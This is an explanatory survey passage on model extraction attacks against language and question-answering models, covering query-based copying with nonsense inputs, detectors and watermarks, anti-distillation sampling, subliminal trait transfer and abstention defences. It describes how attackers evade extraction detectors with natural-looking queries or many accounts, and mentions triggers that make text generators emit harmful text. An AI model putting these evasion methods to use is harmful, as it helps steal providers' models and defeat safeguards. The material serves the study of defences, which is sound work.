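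Liu and colleagues also tested three programs that check queries 50 at a time for extraction. They used two attacks: SeqKD, whose queries look natural, and QEDKS, which generates its own queries. QEDKS started with three questions, used templates to expand them into 498 more, and asked 499 follow-up questions about the answers.

| Detector | Batches of generated queries flagged | Batches of natural-looking queries flagged | Harmless batches wrongly flagged |
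|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| SEAT | 100% | 5% | 0% |
| PRADA | 0% | 5% | 25% |

MMD and SEAT caught every batch of generated queries but almost none of the natural-looking ones. The generated queries were not gibberish, so the detectors probably responded to their repeated templates and narrow range of subjects. An attacker can apparently avoid both detectors by sending messages like those people normally send.

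The test was small, with 20 batches for each attack and only four harmless ones. A detector that flagged half of all harmless batches would still have a one in 16 chance of flagging none of the four. The zeros in the last column are therefore weak evidence that real customers would not trigger false alarms.

Marks hidden in the victim's answers did not reliably identify copies either. Newer watermarks slightly change the choice of words throughout the text instead of planting a few wrong answers. One method, Radioactivity, tests whether a suspected copy has inherited these changes and reports a *p*-value, the probability of a signal at least that strong if there were no watermark. For copies made with SeqKD, the value was 0.355 without a watermark and 0.324 with one, so the test could not tell them apart. For QEDKS it was about 0.00000003 in both cases, so the test strongly indicated a watermark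 even in a copy whose training data had none.

Attackers can also divide their queries among many accounts so that no single account looks suspicious. In *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026) cite a report by Anthropic, which develops Claude, that describes large campaigns of this kind aimed at its models' reasoning, coding and use of tools. They propose a defence that changes only the random numbers a model uses to choose words. The model uses the same random numbers for similar questions from different accounts, so the answers tend to be alike. Each individual account still gets normal, varied answers.

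In the simplest version, which ignores the content of the queries, the *t*-th request from every account receives the same answer. With *K* accounts and *T* requests from each, the attacker gets *KT* answers but only *T* different ones. For many types of model, the usual bound on the gap between a copy's training error and its error on new data is proportional to $1/\sqrt{KT}$ when all the answers are independent, but to $1/\sqrt{T}$ under this defence. With 100 accounts, the defence would therefore make the bound ten times as large.

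Diao and colleagues report that copies trained under the full version of the defence did worse on mathematics and programming tests. The defence links only similar questions, so it should have less effect on an attacker who gives each account a different subject.

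## What do these failures share with extraction by nonsense queries?

A classifier or question-answering model normally gives a definite answer to any text, even text that looks nothing like its training data. Gupta and colleagues point out that developers train these models on well-formed sentences, but the models accept any string of words. Studies of shortened and scrambled text treat the resulting answers as errors. In model extraction, the attacker uses the same kind of answer as a label to train a copy of the model. The copy then does well on real text, so the answers must contain something useful even when the questions mean nothing to people.

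### Five models answer the same nonsense

Krishna and colleagues trained five SQuAD models that differed only in their random seed. All five scored between 90 and 90.5 F1. The researchers then compared the models in pairs, using F1 to measure the word overlap between the two models' answers.

| Questions | Average agreement between two models (F1) |
|---|---|
| SQuAD questions from the training set | 96.9 |
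| SQuAD questions from the development set | 90.4 |
| WIKI queries (real paragraphs, nonsense questions) | 53.0 |
| RANDOM queries (nonsense paragraphs and questions) | 41.2 |

The five models give nearly the same answers to ordinary questions but often differ on nonsense ones. Even then, they agree far more than they would by chance, since a paragraph contains so many possible answers that two random picks would seldom overlap.

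Krishna and colleagues also sorted a large pool of nonsense queries by how well the five models agreed on them. Copies trained on high-agreement queries scored better than copies trained on the same number of random or low-agreement ones, and the difference was largest for small training sets. One possible reason is that high-agreement queries are more like real questions. The researchers suggest that agreement might measure this similarity.

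### What people made of the queries

The researchers gave graduate students sets of twenty questions to test whether people could find meaning in the high-agreement queries. Three students answered each set. The table compares their answers with the reference answers for real questions and with the models' unanimous answers for nonsense queries. The last column compares the students' answers with one another.

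| Questions | Exact match with the reference or the models | F1 with the reference or the models | F1 between students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real SQuAD questions | 77% | 85 | 93.3 |
| WIKI, all five models agree | 23% | 33 | 45.3 |
| RANDOM, all five models agree | 22% | 32 | 29.9 |
| WIKI, no two models agree | – | – | 25.5 |
| RANDOM, no two models agree | – | – | 11.7 |

On the unanimous RANDOM queries, the students agreed with the models about as much as they agreed with each other. Since the students had no consistent reading of these queries, their low match with the models doesn't show that people and models read them differently. The students did agree more on the queries that the models agreed on, which fits the idea that those queries are closer to real questions. But each set had only twenty questions, so one answer changes a student's score by five percentage points.

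The students said in interviews that they had looked for words shared by the question and the paragraph, then picked a name or other entity as the answer. They were answering the questions themselves, and might have matched the models more often if they had tried to predict the models' answers. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes such an experiment with images altered to fool a classifier. People chose the label they thought a computer would give, and for most images their accuracy was well above chance.

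### What the answers must contain

A copy trained on the victim's answers to RANDOM queries got 76.3% of real natural language inference examples right. The task has three labels, so the copy would have got only about a third right if those answers had nothing to do with what the victim had learned. The answers must therefore contain part of the rule the victim learned. A stricter test would be to train another copy on the same queries with the answers shuffled. Krishna and colleagues don't report one, but a gap of more than 40 percentage points over chance is hard to explain if the answers were unrelated to the task.

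The low agreement between victims shows that much of each answer is specific to one model. Copies seem to learn little of this model-specific part. On new nonsense queries, the RANDOM copy's agreement with its victim was only about 9 F1 points higher than the agreement between two separately trained victims. For the WIKI copy, the difference was about 6 points.

On real questions, the copies agreed with their victim less than another victim did. Their agreement with it was 78.1 F1 for RANDOM and 86.6 F1 for WIKI, compared with 90.4 F1 between two victims. We would expect this if the copies had mainly learned what all the victims share, and had learned it imperfectly.

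Ordinary sentences seem to transfer more of a model's individual behavior to a copy than nonsense queries do. In Wallace and colleagues' translation study, copies resembled the original systems more than two systems trained on the same data resembled each other. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, because a sentence has many acceptable translations and a translation system therefore has more individual behavior for a copy to learn.

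A model's answers can also reveal information about inputs that nobody queried. *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025) describes a GPT-2 model that memorised 6,000 sequences of three random numbers, each assigned one of 1,000 classes at random, so there was no rule to learn. A second GPT-2 model trained on the first model's probabilities for 80% of the sequences, then classified more than 60% of the others correctly, where guessing would succeed 0.1% of the time. The probabilities for one sequence apparently contained information about what the first model had memorised about others. This is probably not the main reason that extraction works, because Krishna and colleagues' classifiers were almost as easy to copy when the attacker received only the chosen labels, without probabilities.

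### Shared words and question types

The simplest explanation for the shared part is that all the victims had learned to look for words that appear in both the question and the paragraph. In one WIKI query, the paragraph mentions "the proximity of Ottoman forces", and the question is "For The proximity to the from untenable more?" The victim answered "Ottoman forces", which follows the shared word "proximity" in the paragraph.

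Krishna and colleagues' tests of different query generators support this explanation. In the crudest version, the program drew each word of the paragraph with equal probability and made the question from some of those words, with no opening word or question mark. Almost the only structure left was the overlap in words between question and paragraph. A copy trained on the victim's answers still scored 52.8 F1 on real questions. Adding a question mark and an opening word such as "When" raised the score to 72.6, so the copy probably also learns from the answers what type of answer each question word requires. The triggers that planted "new york" in SQuAD passages exploited the same association between question words and answer types.

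Word overlap alone doesn't determine the answer. The students relied on it too, yet they seldom chose the same words as the models. Even when a question shares ten words with a paragraph, the model's answer depends on which of those words it gives weight to and which nearby phrase it selects. The models may have learned similar ways of making these choices that people don't share.

### Predictive features that people do not use

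Krishna and colleagues mention a theory of this kind from image recognition. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that photographs contain patterns that predict the right label but mean nothing to people. They define a feature as a function *f* that turns an input *x* into a number. With two classes, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if it meets the condition on the left, and robust if it also meets the one on the right:

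$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big] \ge \rho > 0 \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

Here Δ(*x*) is the set of small changes an attacker may make, and "inf" gives the value under the most damaging one. Suppose a feature is always +1 or −1 and matches the label on 90% of photographs. The left quantity is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the feature is useful. If a tiny change to any photograph can make the feature contradict the label, the right quantity is −1. The feature is then useful but not robust, and a classifier that relies on it will be accurate on normal photographs but easy to fool.

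To show that such features exist, the researchers slightly altered each training image in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, until a standard network put it in a different class. They then labelled the image as that class. To a person, the new dataset looked entirely mislabelled. When the researchers chose the new classes at random, a network trained on these images classified 63.3% of normal test photographs correctly. When they instead gave each class a fixed replacement, for example turning all cats into dogs, accuracy was 43.7%. Guessing would score 10%, and normal training reached 95.3%.

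The second result is especially strong evidence because everything a person can see in those images suggests the wrong class, so the network could do well on normal photographs only by learning from the tiny alterations. Different networks trained on similar data would tend to learn the same features, which may be why an input that fools one often fools another. Ilyas and colleagues found that the network designs that learned most from the relabelled images were also fooled most often by examples built for the original network.

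In this experiment, as in extraction with nonsense queries, one network's answers look wrong or arbitrary to people, but a second network learns from them to handle real inputs. However, Ilyas and colleagues used gradients to push each image towards its new label, while the words in a RANDOM query are chosen by chance. Their result shows that such features can exist, but it has not been shown that nonsense queries contain them.

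Researchers also disagree about how real non-robust features are. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, trained networks on images containing only these features. On one dataset, networks that learned from labels kept 64.5% of the accuracy they had with normal images. Networks that first learned without labels, by matching altered versions of the same image, kept only 7.4%. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that work for one method of training. This objection applies less to extraction, because the victim and the copy both learn the task from labels.

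Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, say there is still no consensus on why small changes to an input fool networks. They suspect superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with one another. This may be compatible with the explanation that networks rely on non-robust features. According to *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), training a network to resist such changes makes it drop non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to fit into the same space.

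Models may also rely on different predictive features. A second network of the same design did poorly with the leftover pixels that Carter and colleagues tested, and two networks of other designs did about as badly, at 29.2% and 27.5% accuracy. If text offers a similar choice of patterns, two SQuAD models could both rely on real regularities in the data and still disagree about most nonsense.

### A common starting point

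The five victims and most of the copies also started from the same pre-trained BERT network, so some of their agreement on nonsense may come from that network rather than from SQuAD. Shared pre-training doesn't guarantee agreement, since the victims agreed with each other at only 41.2 F1 on RANDOM queries. It isn't necessary for extraction either, because XLNet, which was pre-trained differently, produced better copies of a BERT victim than BERT did.

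Extraction does seem to work better, though, when the victim and the copy are based on the same model. With WIKI queries, copies based on the smaller version of BERT scored 83.0 F1 when the victim was also the smaller version, and 81.2 when it was the larger one. The larger version is normally more accurate, so its copies would have been expected to score higher.

Recent work on subliminal learning in large language models provides stronger evidence that a common starting point matters. In subliminal learning, a "student" model acquires a trait from a "teacher" through text with no visible connection to the trait. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model prompted to love cats wrote one million number sequences, and two other models were trained on them. The student that started as the same Qwen model then named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers. The Llama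 student did so in only a few percent, up from none of 1,000 before training.

Skills can pass between related models in this way too. In *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to write better code, then trained a student on 5,664 of the teacher's one-word answers to prompts that had nothing to do with code. Both started as the same small Qwen model. The student solved 51.2% of a set of programming problems, while control students trained on the same words attached to the wrong prompts solved 45.9%. The gain is modest, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.2 to 9.6 percentage points. But the control shows that the information lay in which answer went with which prompt. The BERT experiments had no such control.

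Shared words and question types have the most direct support of the three explanations, because changing them in the queries changed the quality of the copies. Pre-training explains how such crude cues can be enough to train a working copy, and it may also account for part of the victims' agreement. Comparing victims based on different pre-trained networks would show how large that part is. The theory of predictive features is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it on these queries.

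### How the cases compare

The table sets extraction with random words beside the failures. The last column asks whether it would help if the model declined to answer.

| Case | Can people read the text? | Access needed | Use of the output | Does the effect transfer? | Would abstaining help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortened questions | The words, but not the question | Gradients or probabilities | Evidence of overconfidence | Often | Yes |
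| Scrambled sentences | With difficulty | None | Evidence that a model ignores word order | Yes | Yes |
| Misspelled source text | Mostly | None | The translation a user wants | Yes, but much less to newer systems | No |
| Triggers for classifiers | The review, but not the trigger | Gradients to find one, none to use it | A wrong label | Often | Partly |
| Triggers for text generators | Usually not | Gradients to find one, none to use it | Harmful text | Inconsistently | Yes, if the model refuses |
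| Random queries | No | Answers to queries | Training labels | Yes, to copies with a different design | Partly, by raising the cost |

Transfer between models is hardest to predict for triggers. Subhash and colleagues report that some triggers transfer easily, but many of those that Meade and colleagues tested did not.

Misspelled source text is the least like the other inputs because it still has a correct translation, which the system fails to produce, whereas random words given to a SQuAD model have no correct answer. Garbled translations would also be less useful to an attacker, since a copy trained on them would presumably learn to translate badly.

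Translation systems can also fail in the opposite way. Wallace and colleagues found a nonsense string that Google's system, in April 2020, translated into a clear German sentence threatening to bomb a country. This failure belongs with those of the text generators, because the input had no meaning to preserve.

### Would uncertainty about nonsense solve every case?

Gupta and colleagues argue that a reliable model should respond to meaningless input by picking a label at random, with low confidence. With three labels, its confidence would be about one third, and it would repeat its original prediction about a third of the time. For classifiers, this behaviour could both fix the overconfidence and block extraction by nonsense queries, because random answers, like those in Krishna and colleagues' defence, contain no information about the rule the model has learned.

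Lowering a model's confidence on nonsense queries might not be enough to prevent extraction. Suppose retraining changes the model's probabilities for one such query from 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 to 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33. The model is now suitably uncertain, but its most probable label is the same, so an attacker who trains only on the top label would receive the same data. Entropy regularisation, which Feng and colleagues used on shortened text, could have this result because it doesn't require the order of the labels to become random.

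An explicit "no answer" option is more effective against RANDOM queries. When Krishna and colleagues' victim had that option, the copy made with RANDOM queries averaged 48.8 F1. About half the questions in the test set were unanswerable, so always answering "no answer" would score about 50. The WIKI copy reached 64.3 and the victim 80.4, so the option gave much less protection when the paragraphs were real.

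A provider could also detect nonsense by training several models and withholding the answer whenever they disagree. Krishna and colleagues cite earlier research in which a group of classifiers recognised unfamiliar inputs better than a single overconfident one did. Carter and colleagues found that averaging several image networks partly reduced their reliance on meaningless pixels. In the case of extraction, however, the provider would refuse the low-agreement queries and answer the high-agreement ones, which make the best training data. The attacker would need more queries, but the answered ones would be more useful for training.

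Abstaining is a poor solution when part of the text still has meaning. A favourable film review with three stray words in front of it is still favourable, and a classifier that ignored those words would be more useful than one that refused to answer. If the classifier refused, anyone could make it reject a text by pasting in a trigger. A translation system that refused misspelled text would give no translation instead of a bad one, and people who make many spelling mistakes would lose the service most often.

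Uncertainty about nonsense also wouldn't stop an attacker who sends ordinary sentences, which can be very good training material. In one experiment by Wallace and colleagues, a copy trained on a victim model's translations learned faster than the victim had from human translations of the same sentences. They suggest that a model's translations are simpler than people's and so easier to learn from.
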